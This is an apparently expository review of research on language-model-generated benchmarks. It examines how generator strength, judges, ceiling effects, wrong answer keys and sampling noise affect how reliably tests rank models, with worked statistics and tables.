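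On open-ended questions, size made no difference on average, with the small generators at 0.56 and the rest at 0.55. Gemma 3 4B came second of the 13 generators, and GPT-4.1 came second to last. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that the generators that write good multiple-choice questions also write good open-ended ones. The Pearson results support this, since the generators' order on multiple-choice questions correlates at 0.63 with their order on open-ended ones. But in the Spearman results, which matter more for ranking, that correlation is only 0.26.

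Small generators seem to have failed for a different reason from GPT-4.1 mini. Scores on Llama-3.2-3B's multiple-choice test followed the human scores about as well as scores on GPT-4.1's test did, so the test can't have been so easy that every model passed. Its answer keys were probably worse. Llama 4 Maverick, given the passage, graded all the keys from 1 to 10. The larger generators averaged above 9.5, and the smaller ones scored noticeably lower. Multiple-choice questions also give a small generator more chances to make a mistake, because it has to write three options that are definitely false and one that is true. This may be why the small generators did relatively better on open-ended questions.

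Some questions had little to do with the passage. Given a text about Queen Victoria's lonely childhood, phi-4 asked how the British Empire's education policies had shaped the leadership qualities needed in the 21st century. A model can answer that with generalities, without knowing anything about Victoria. phi-4's tests had the second-lowest Pearson correlations in both formats; only GPT-4.1 mini's were lower.

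Majurski and Matuszek also compared their method with a harder multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro, using questions that GPT-OSS-120B wrote from textbooks to imitate six of the benchmark's subjects. Model rankings on the generated questions and on MMLU-Pro had a Spearman correlation of 0.83, which is high given that the textbooks and the benchmark covered different topics within each subject. Majurski and Matuszek still don't consider their method ready for testing the strongest models.

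### Answering questions and writing them

Size is only a rough guide to a model's ability. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models answer questions with how well they write them. Six generators wrote tests of computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and feel). Each worked from a summary of an existing benchmark's topics and had to meet quotas for difficulty and question format. Ten models then took the tests, and automatic checks removed 1,776 of the 16,669 questions because they were badly formatted, ambiguous or impossible to mark, or had a wrong answer key.

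| Generator | Removed as broken | Mean discrimination | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 81% |

Discrimination here is the item-rest correlation, averaged over the remaining items that could be marked simply right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave each generator a single quality score that combined this average with its share of broken items and its share of items with negative discrimination. The score had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the models' strength at answering questions. That figure covers only the models that both wrote and answered questions, at most eight, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

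The results for computer science in English, where the researchers added two generators, show that a model's ability to answer questions can differ widely from its ability to write discriminating ones. The Llama models answered 82% of other families' questions correctly, the lowest share of any family, yet Llama 4 Maverick wrote the second most discriminating test. DeepSeek's model answered 91% correctly and wrote the least discriminating test. Grok 4.1 Fast did best at both answering and writing questions.

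A generator's quality also depended on the language and the subject. In Chinese computer science, Llama 4 Maverick's test had the lowest discrimination, and the checks removed 24% of its items. Qwen3-Next wrote the most discriminating test there (0.434), although it came last overall. No general measure of strength could predict both results. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) also found that no generator was best throughout.

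Zheng and colleagues report that generators that wrote more broken items also wrote less discriminating ones, with a correlation of −0.62. They suggest that many tests look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on the six generators in the table and weakens to −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The checks may also be stricter than necessary. In a sample of 146 items, at least one of two human raters found a fatal flaw in only five.

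Easiness doesn't explain why some of these tests discriminated better than others. Mean pass rates were all between 81% and 86%, and their correlation with discrimination across the six generators was 0.08. GPT-5 mini's items were about as easy as the other generators', but success on them depended more on ability. All six generators produced fairly easy tests, even though the quotas included hard, multi-step questions.

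The quotas also included some adversarial items, which are questions aimed at mistakes models are likely to make. How well these worked varied widely. The most extreme result came from Qwen3-Next's Chinese theory-of-mind test, where strong models scored 62 percentage points lower on the adversarial items than on the standard ones. Clever questions could explain a drop that large, but so could wrong answer keys, and Qwen3-Next had the highest rates of both broken items and items with negative discrimination.

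Some generators had trouble with their own questions. In English computer science, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 79% of its own questions and 88% of those written by other model families. This seems to contradict the idea that a generator can write a correct answer key only for questions it can answer. But the models had to answer without showing their reasoning, whereas a generator had to write an explanation with each question, which may have helped it get the key right. Some keys that passed the checks may also have been wrong.

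Zheng and colleagues checked whether the synthetic tests kept the models in the right order by using Kendall's τ to compare each ranking with a reference. They allowed the reference to come either from the original benchmark or from the combined results of the synthetic tests, though a combined reference could hide any fault that the tests shared. Agreement varied sharply between subjects and languages. In some, the choice of generator hardly affected the ranking, while in others the rankings were much less stable. Zheng and colleagues link the unstable cases to low discrimination and to the removal of many items.

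### Requests without an answer key

Most of the questions so far have had a right answer. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), generators wrote open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots, such as one for an explanation of how electric vehicles are disrupting car manufacturers' supply chains. Another language model, the judge, graded each answer from 1 to 6. The paper compared the resulting rankings with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

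The English pool had 22 models, which form 231 pairs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, pairwise accuracy was 0.853 for requests Claude also wrote, 0.771 for those by Qwen2.5-3B and 0.792 for those by Qwen2.5-72B. The next table converts these figures, and those for the other generators and languages, into counts of correctly ordered pairs.

| Generator | English (231 pairs) | Chinese (231 pairs) | French (66 pairs) | Korean (78 pairs) |
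|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 197 | 193 | 56 | 66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 194 | 52 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 195 | 55 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 181 | 191 | 53 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 186 | 195 | 55 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 183 | 192 | 52 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 183 | 190 | 54 | 66 |

In English, the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters got only five more pairs right than the one with 3 billion. Moving one model five places up or down the ranking changes the order of five pairs, so one model could account for the whole difference. In Chinese and French, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better than the largest. Claude's lead over Qwen2.5-3B is larger in English, at 19 pairs, but it shrinks to one pair in French and reverses in Chinese. The worst result in the table came from a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, which got 51 of 78 pairs right in Korean. Poor Korean seems a likelier cause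 than low general ability, since the same model did well in Chinese.

The judge mattered more than the generator. In the English results, the best and worst generators differ by about 11 correctly ordered pairs when averaged over all seven judges, while the best and worst judges differ by 26 when averaged over the generators. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, only 172 pairs were in the right order even when Claude wrote the requests.

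Generator strength may have mattered so little because the researchers' template determined much of each request. It specified the topic, difficulty, style, length and type of writer, such as a bored teenager or an expert. With nearly ten million possible combinations, even a weak generator had to produce varied requests. Adding more of these attributes raised pairwise accuracy by over six percentage points, or about 14 pairs, which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen generators.

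Grading answers on a scale can also preserve differences that right-or-wrong marking loses. Suppose model A gets a 6 on 60% of requests and a 5 on the rest, for an average of 5.6. Model B gets a 6 on 20%, a 5 on 70% and a 4 on 10%, for an average of 5.1. If any grade of 4 or more counts as a pass, both models pass everything and the test can't separate them. On the 6-point scale, they are half a point apart. With 500 requests, the standard error of that difference is only about 0.03, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. An easy request can therefore still be useful if all the models pass it, because some may answer it better than others.

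This only works if the judge can recognise the better answer. If it gave every competent answer a 6, strong models would again get the same score, and if it scored long answers higher, it would separate models by length rather than quality. The reference is also based on voters' preferences, so a judge that rewards the same qualities as the voters may agree with them even where those qualities have little to do with ability.

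The figures also partly reflect the wide range of model sizes in the pool, from 1 billion parameters to about 70 billion for several models, which makes many pairs easy to order. The order was less reliable near the top. Chatbot Arena voters placed Llama-3.1-70B second of the 22 models, but it came ninth on Claude's test.

Pombal and colleagues also had Claude grade answers to human requests from Chatbot Arena. Its grades put 209 of the 231 English model pairs in the right order, about a dozen more than when Claude wrote the requests. The comparison favours the human requests because they come from the same website as the reference ranking, but the gap is more than twice as large as the one between requests written by Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B.

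### Replacing the generator with a stronger one

A more direct way to test generator strength is to keep the source material and replace the generator. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) did this in *EPIQAL* with a benchmark based on research articles about tropical diseases. One part asks for facts stated in the article, a second requires several steps of inference, and a third asks for the study's conclusions with the discussion section removed. The models see the article when they answer, unlike in Majurski and Matuszek's experiment.

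Qwen3-30B wrote the original questions. The researchers then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from another company, write new ones from 50 articles for each part. The first two columns of figures give the average share of questions that 13 models answered fully correctly, and the last column gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Part | Qwen3-30B's questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's questions | Rank correlation |
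|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Inference | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Conclusions | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

With the stronger generator, the inference and conclusion questions became harder but the fact questions became easier. The average item variance can't exceed 0.177 at an average pass rate of 0.77, and this limit falls to 0.106 at 0.88. Finding a fact in an article is easy for any capable model, and a stronger generator can't do much to change that. It may make the task easier by phrasing the question more clearly and supplying a correct answer key more often.

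The experiment is small, and Wei and colleagues call it preliminary. With about 50 questions per part, each of the new averages could be off by several points. The original averages also cover the whole benchmark, not just the same 50 articles. The parts went through different checks, too. The researchers tried to make easy inference and conclusion questions harder by rewording them, but did not do this for the fact questions.

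Qwen3-30B, which wrote the original inference questions, answered 57% of them correctly without step-by-step reasoning and ranked ninth of 15 models. The best model in that setting, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 82%, so the questions were far from easy even for the strongest model. This fits the earlier point that a generator with documents and other models to check its answer keys can write questions it can't answer reliably.

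### Valid questions that are easier than human ones

The comparison between Claude's requests and human ones had no answer keys. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared human and synthetic reading-comprehension questions, using two benchmarks that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA tests whether models understand negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing or adding numbers in a passage. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models available at the time of the experiment, generated the synthetic questions.

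At first, GPT-4 Turbo followed the guidelines poorly. With prompts the researchers designed from scratch, only 37.5% of its questions for CondaQA and 25% for DROP were valid, in small samples. The researchers then had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed a series of automatic checks. In larger samples, 72.8% of the resulting questions for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP were valid.

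Both benchmarks also include edited versions of their texts or questions. For example, one CondaQA passage says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and an edited version says that it destroyed the guitar too. A model that understands the passage should change its answer when asked whether he could use his guitar after the fire. Some of the scoring gives credit only if a model answers every version correctly, which can reveal differences that are hard to see in single-question scores. If mistakes were independent, models that get 95% and 98% of single questions right would get 81% and 92% of four-version sets right.

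In a user study, researchers comparing the two kinds of edits generally preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely. But the human edits were harder for models and produced different rankings, especially when models had to answer whole sets correctly. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits followed the guidelines better because they were simpler. Checking only whether synthetic questions are valid would miss this problem and might make it worse, since simple questions are more likely to pass.

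The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because DROP's human writers had to write questions that BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, couldn't answer. GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement, because Gill and colleagues worried that writing questions to defeat a particular model causes its own problems. Part of DROP's extra difficulty may therefore come from this requirement rather than from people being better at writing hard questions.

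### How far weakness explains easy tests

The experiments suggest that a generator needs some minimum ability to write sound questions, but that more strength beyond that doesn't consistently improve them. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters wrote poor multiple-choice tests, probably because their answer keys had errors and not because the questions were too easy. Among larger generators, the order from best to worst changes with the language, subject and question format. GPT-4.1's open-ended questions produced a worse ranking than Gemma 3 4B's, which a lack of strength can't explain.

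The type of task has a clearer effect on difficulty than the strength of the generator. Questions about facts in a text that the models can see stay easy even when a stronger model writes them, while strong models score further below the maximum on questions that need several steps of inference. If a judge scores answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong, a test can separate models even on requests that all of them can handle. A fairly weak generator may then be good enough, provided the judge is strong.

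The evidence on style is more mixed. No experiment shortened a generator's questions without changing anything else, so length may partly be a proxy for other faults, such as implausible wrong options. Pombal and colleagues' template experiment is better evidence that style matters, because they varied the instructions directly and the rankings improved.

None of these studies fully tests the argument that a weak generator working from its own knowledge can write correct answer keys only for easy questions. Majurski and Matuszek, Wei and colleagues, and Gill and colleagues all gave their generators a text to work from. Zheng and colleagues' generators worked mostly from their own knowledge, but they were too similar in strength to show what a much weaker one would do. The tests they wrote were all fairly easy for a pool of comparable models, which is consistent with the argument. A proper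 experiment would use generators of very different strengths from one family, give them no documents, and compare the item variance of their questions in a pool of much stronger models.

These experiments also used models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 mini. The comparisons between generators may still hold, but current models would probably have higher pass rates. Zheng and colleagues' pool of models already answered their questions correctly more than 80% of the time, so the scores of today's strongest models would have even less room to differ.

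## How lost variance turns a ranking into noise

Scores vary less by chance on a very easy test than on a harder one, but a better model's expected lead shrinks even faster as the test gets easier. A model that passes 99% of the questions has little room for good or bad luck, so a small lead near the top of the scale may look more trustworthy than it is.

### The gap and the noise near the ceiling

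Suppose two models of similar ability answer n equally hard questions and pass a share p of them on average. In the item response model with a discrimination of 1, the chance of passing rises with ability at a rate of p(1 − p). If the models' abilities differ by d, their expected scores differ by about

gap = p(1 − p)d

The chance error in one model's score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the two models' errors are independent, the variance of the difference is twice as large, and its standard error is

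SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z, the size of the gap in units of noise:

z = d√(np(1 − p)/2)

The gap is proportional to p(1 − p), but the noise is proportional to its square root. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gap shrinks to about 1/25 of its size and the noise to about 1/5. The table shows the result for an ability difference of 0.5 and a test of 500 questions. The last column gives the chance that the better model gets the higher score, assuming normally distributed errors.

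| Share passed | Expected gap (points) | Standard error (points) | z | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 3.2 | 3.95 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.37 | 99% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.35 | 91% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 78% |

A longer test can make up for the lost variance. A 95% chance of ordering these two models correctly takes 87 questions at p = 0.5, about 740 at p = 0.97, and about 2,200 at p = 0.99.

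Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the ranking less reliable at the same average score. Suppose both models are certain to pass 470 of the 500 questions and have about an even chance on each of the other 30. The average is again 97%, but the better model's expected lead is 3.75 questions instead of 7.3, and its chance of coming out ahead is 83% instead of 91%.

### Questions on which two models disagree

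The table treats the two models' errors as independent. In practice both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones, so it is better to compare their answers question by question. Let b be the number of questions that A passes and B fails, and c the number that B passes and A fails. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only these two numbers:

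z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the square of this quantity to compare models' results in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts one from the difference between b and c before squaring.

Suppose A fails 11 of 500 questions and B fails 19, so they score 97.8% and 96.2%. If B fails the same 11 questions as A and eight more, all eight disagreements favour A, and z is 2.8. If the two models have no failures in common, the disagreements split 19 to 11 in A's favour, and z is only 1.5. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only percentages can't tell whether the evidence for A's lead is strong or weak.

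With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than a normal approximation. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur 0.8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would occur 20% of the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses a split of 8 to 1, and a split at least that uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. Compared with 8 to 0, the one question in the other direction makes the evidence about five times weaker by this measure.

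Models usually do share many of their failures. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, using the formula

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

On many of these benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the models' errors were independent, it would be √2 (about 1.4) times as large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the researcher treats their errors as independent. A paired comparison lowers that threshold to 8 points. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers it further, to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the noise comes from a model answering the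 same problem differently on different attempts.

Pairing makes a given lead more convincing, but it doesn't enlarge a lead that easy questions have shrunk. In the example with 470 certain passes, the paired standard error is 3.9 questions instead of the 5.4 given by the independence formula, but the expected lead is still only about half what it would be if all 500 questions were equally hard.

Other problems make scores noisier than these formulas suggest. Generators often write several questions from one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for such groups. On some benchmarks, it produced standard errors up to three times as large as the simple formula's. At that extreme, 500 questions provide about as much evidence as 56 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for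 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A leaderboard also compares many pairs of models at once, which makes at least one false difference more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations.

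The same paper compares six real models of similar strength on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and only three still did after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test had plenty of variance, since p(1 − p) is about 0.19 at those scores. On 1,497 questions that the models passed 97% of the time, the same difference in ability between the best and the worst would produce a gap of 0.8 points instead of 5.3. If the errors are independent, z for that pair would fall from 3.3 to 1.3, so even the best and worst models would be hard to tell apart.

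### Reliability and agreement with a reference

The reliability of a test describes the same problem for a whole pool. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Reliability limits how well a test can agree with any reference. Chance errors have nothing to do with the reference scores, so they leave the covariance between the two sets of scores unchanged on average. But they increase the standard deviation of the test scores, which is in the denominator of the correlation. The result is

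observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Even if the test measures exactly what the reference measures, the expected correlation between them can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. The next table gives this limit for 500 equally hard questions and two pools of models. The standard deviation of the models' abilities is 0.5 in the varied pool and 0.2 in the close pool, which might resemble the leaders of a ranking.

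| Share passed | Varied pool: reliability | Varied pool: highest correlation | Close pool: reliability | Close pool: highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 97% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.41 means that the test orders about 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Errors in the reference lower the correlation further, since the reference's reliability enters the formula in the same way as the test's. A reference reliability of 0.8 lowers a limit of 0.74 to 0.67. A weak correlation with human votes may therefore mean that the test measures the wrong thing or that it measures the right thing too imprecisely.

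*Signal and Noise* (2025) provides some evidence that the ratio of score spread to noise matters more than either one alone. The researchers used the ranking of small models on each benchmark to predict the ranking of larger ones. The accuracy of these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio, calculated from the small models' scores, but didn't correlate with the spread or the noise separately. They measured noise by how much a model's score moved between the last few saved versions of its training, which isn't the same as the error from having a limited number of questions. The finding still counts against judging a benchmark by its score spread alone.

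### Wrong keys among the last few failures

A few errors in the answer key do little harm to a ranking when models fail half the questions, but when the top models answer almost every question correctly, those errors can outweigh the real difference between them.

In the first table, the better of two models at 99% has an expected lead of 2.5 questions out of 500. Suppose ten of the answer keys, or 2%, are wrong. If both models gave the true answer to all ten questions, both would lose ten points and the order wouldn't change. But a wrong key is often a tempting mistake, which the weaker model is more likely to make. Say the better model makes that mistake on 20% of the ten questions and the weaker one on 40%. The weaker model then gains an average of two points on the better one, whose expected lead falls to 0.4. The better model's chance of getting the higher score drops from 78% to about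 55%. With five wrong keys, or 1%, the chance is 66%.

The effect can be larger if the generator is one of the models being ranked. A generator that repeated all ten of its mistakes would score all ten points, four times the better model's expected lead.

Wrong-key rates of 1 to 2% are realistic even for tests that people wrote. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models scored highly. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model failed. In the 14 benchmarks with a count of wrong keys, the rate ranged from zero to 2.4%. Badly written questions, such as ambiguous or contradictory ones, were much more common. One GSM8K question mentions ten cattle stalls and later divides the cows among twenty. The researchers list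 26 bad questions in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, or about 9%, though they give 5% elsewhere in the paper.

These counts are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key. In most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faults in the test. Some failures were real, since on most of the benchmarks no model had a perfect score even after the researchers removed or corrected the faulty questions. The remaining differences between models are genuine, but on the original tests they are mixed with a larger number of false failures.

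### Ties

Exact ties are especially common on short tests when scores are close to the maximum. Suppose the same two models take 100 questions and each gets about one wrong. The better model scores higher 48% of the time, the weaker one scores higher 22% of the time, and they tie the other 30%.

For pairs like this one, pairwise accuracy would be 48% if ties count as zero, 63% if they count as half a point, and 68% if they are left out. Kendall's τ would be 0.26 in its simplest form and 0.31 in a common version that corrects for ties. The choice of scoring rule can therefore decide which of two tests looks better. Spearman's ρ gives tied models the average of the ranks they share, and it is undefined if every model ties. A leaderboard that lists tied models alphabetically can also mislead readers, who may take the order for a ranking.

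### How many benchmarks have lost their spread

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this problem in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions, the index is

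S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score and approaches zero as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. An index of 0.7 means the gap is only 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

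The count depends on the formula's standard error, which divides by √n rather than the usual n, so a test of 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. The researchers chose √n to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. When they used n instead, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% kept the same saturation level.

MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shows how much this matters. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the full n, the index would be about 0.14, which counts as low. Yet the ordinary formula doesn't show that the five models differ. If five equally good models took a 500-question test at this level, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 1.2 percentage points by chance alone, or about 0.9 if the models shared failures to the extent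 Wang found typical. The observed gap is 1.0. The order of the top five could therefore be entirely due to chance, although the index exaggerates how little a test of this length can detect.

A test can also have a high index without being easy. On LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, the top five models scored within about one point of each other at roughly 79%, and the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, since the test no longer separates the models even though they haven't reached its ceiling. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore includes tests with different problems.

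The study also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, though this is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with 55% of those over five years old at the high level or above, compared with 43% of those from the last two years. The age trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the most consistent factors when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

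Several common precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. Open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than those with fixed answer options. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Using a template to produce questions had no significant effect on saturation.

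The study shows that saturation is common among tests that people wrote. It can't show whether tests written by language models lose their spread of scores sooner, because few of the 60 benchmarks were fully synthetic. Those few had low saturation, but they were also recent.

### Low agreement without much sampling error

Zhou and colleagues also studied existing benchmarks, most of which use exam questions or problems written by people. For each item, they estimated how much the chance of passing would rise with ability at the best model's level, which is the slope in the derivation above. On GSM8K the average slope was 0.0038, so a lead of 0.5 in ability at the top would raise the score by about 0.2 percentage points, or two or three of the 1,319 problems. If the models score about 95%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.85 points, four times the expected lead.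 The slope was nearly four times as steep, at 0.0145, on TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems from mathematics and science.

A benchmark can have high average discrimination and still provide little information about the models, because discrimination helps only when the questions' difficulty is near the models' own level. GSM8K had the second-highest discrimination of the 11 benchmarks but the lowest average information about the models. GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, had the lowest discrimination and the highest information.

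However, sampling noise doesn't explain all of the study's results. The strong models' scores on all 41,871 items had a variance of 0.0010, or a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. With so many items, the sampling error in one score is at most about 0.24 points, so the reliability is above 0.99. According to the attenuation formula, sampling error should hardly have reduced the agreement with human votes, but τ was only 0.24. The published values fit a group of seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. In a group of that size, a τ of 0.24 means that the items ordered 13 pairs as the voters did and eight the other way.

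The order on the full set must therefore reflect something real that the voters didn't value, or errors in the votes. HellaSwag and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, supply 58% of the items, so they weigh heavily if every item counts equally. Both are among the easiest benchmarks in the study and have high estimated guessing rates. Besides broken items, the differences between strong models may come from familiarity with a question format or from having seen some questions in training. More questions of the same kind would measure these differences more precisely without improving the ranking. The much smaller set of 1,000 informative items ordered 20 of the 21 pairs as the voters did.

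### One pair of models on four tests

A ceiling can hide a difference that other tests reveal. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the official release of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a version they had trained further on materials research. MaScQA, an older test, has 650 questions from a graduate entrance exam.

| Test | Source of the questions | Official Qwen | Adapted Qwen | Gap (points) |
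|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaScQA | Entrance exam | 94.8% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| MSQA | Language models, working from research papers | 65.2% | 73.8% | 8.6 |
| MatSciBench | University textbooks | 58.4% | 72.4% | 14.0 |
| FrontierMat | Annotators, working from recent research | 36.7% | 55.4% | 18.7 |

On MaScQA, the models' scores differ by less than one question. The other three tests separate the models clearly, and language models wrote the questions for one of them, MSQA. A synthetic test can therefore separate models that an exam for people no longer separates.

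The ceiling probably isn't the only reason for the tiny gap on MaScQA. If both tests measured the same ability with equally hard questions, the difference on FrontierMat would put the adapted model at about 97.5% on MaScQA. That would be a gap of 2.7 points, or about 18 questions, which a test of this length should usually detect. Either the two models know much the same exam material, or no model can get many of the remaining 5% of MaScQA questions right because of faults in the test.

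The gap on FrontierMat may also exaggerate how much better the adapted model is in general. No FrontierMat question was in its training data, but the researchers designed the training with the benchmark's results in mind and included practice questions in similar formats. On six general benchmarks, the two models averaged 79.0% and 79.8%. The official model also ran out of space on 7.6% of its responses to questions with several correct answers, too few to explain the gap.

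Annotators with graduate training in materials science wrote FrontierMat's 330 questions from experimental studies. Two language models checked the questions against the sources, and specialists reviewed every one. Even so, 153 of the questions gave the same score to all six models in the item analysis, so nearly half the test had no variance in that pool. Many were too hard rather than too easy, since none of the five general-purpose models fully solved 129 of the 330. Of the 177 questions that did separate models, 73% correlated positively with the score on the rest of the test. The top two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol, scored 53.7% and 51.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

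## Why a pool of small models keeps more spread

A question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so a test that every strong model passes can still give small models a wide range of scores.

### One easy item in two pools

In this example, three small models and three large ones answer an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −2. The last column shows the reliability of a test of 100 such items.

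| Pool | Abilities | Chances of passing | Gap between best and worst (points) | Reliability of 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | −2.5, −2, −1 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.73 | 35.4 | 0.90 |
| Large models | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.971, 0.982, 0.989 | 1.8 | 0.23 |

Raising ability from −2.5 to −2 adds 12 points to the expected score. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds 1.1 points, and from 2 to 2.5 adds 0.7.

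The comparison slightly favours the small models, because their abilities span 1.5 units and the large models' span only one. If the best small model had an ability of −1.5 instead of −1, both pools would span one unit, the gap among the small models would be 24.5 points, and the reliability would be 0.81. Most of the contrast therefore comes from how far each pool is from the item's difficulty, and a smaller part from the small models' wider range of abilities.

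Real strong models may often be in the same position as the large pool. In the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, even the hardest questions were well below the ability of the best models.

### Whether small models differ more in ability

Small models may also differ more from each other than large ones do. A pool of small models can range from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, a sixteenfold difference, and some may have had far more training data or tuning than others. The leading models may be more alike if their developers use similar data and methods.

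A harder test can help distinguish the two explanations. If small models spread out only because the questions suit their level, the two pools should have about the same spread on a test that is neither too easy nor too hard for either pool. If the small models really differ more from one another, their scores should still be more spread out on that test.

Another check is to convert each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If all the questions are equally hard, this undoes the compression near the top. In the example, the large models' scores become 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, evenly spaced like their abilities. But the conversion also stretches chance errors. On a test of 100 questions, one extra mistake moves a model at 98% by 0.42 and a model at 50% by 0.04. Log-odds can therefore show whether two pools differ in their range of ability, but they can't restore information that an easy test didn't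 provide.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses results from 447 models on MMLU-Pro, where scores ran from 10% to 59%, so no model was near the ceiling. Among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, 33.3% of pairs were less than five points apart, compared with 35.7% among models with 68 to 72 billion. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, these shares correspond to standard deviations of about 8.2 and 7.6 points, so the small models were hardly more spread out than the large ones. Only 6.9% of pairs with one small and one large model were that close.

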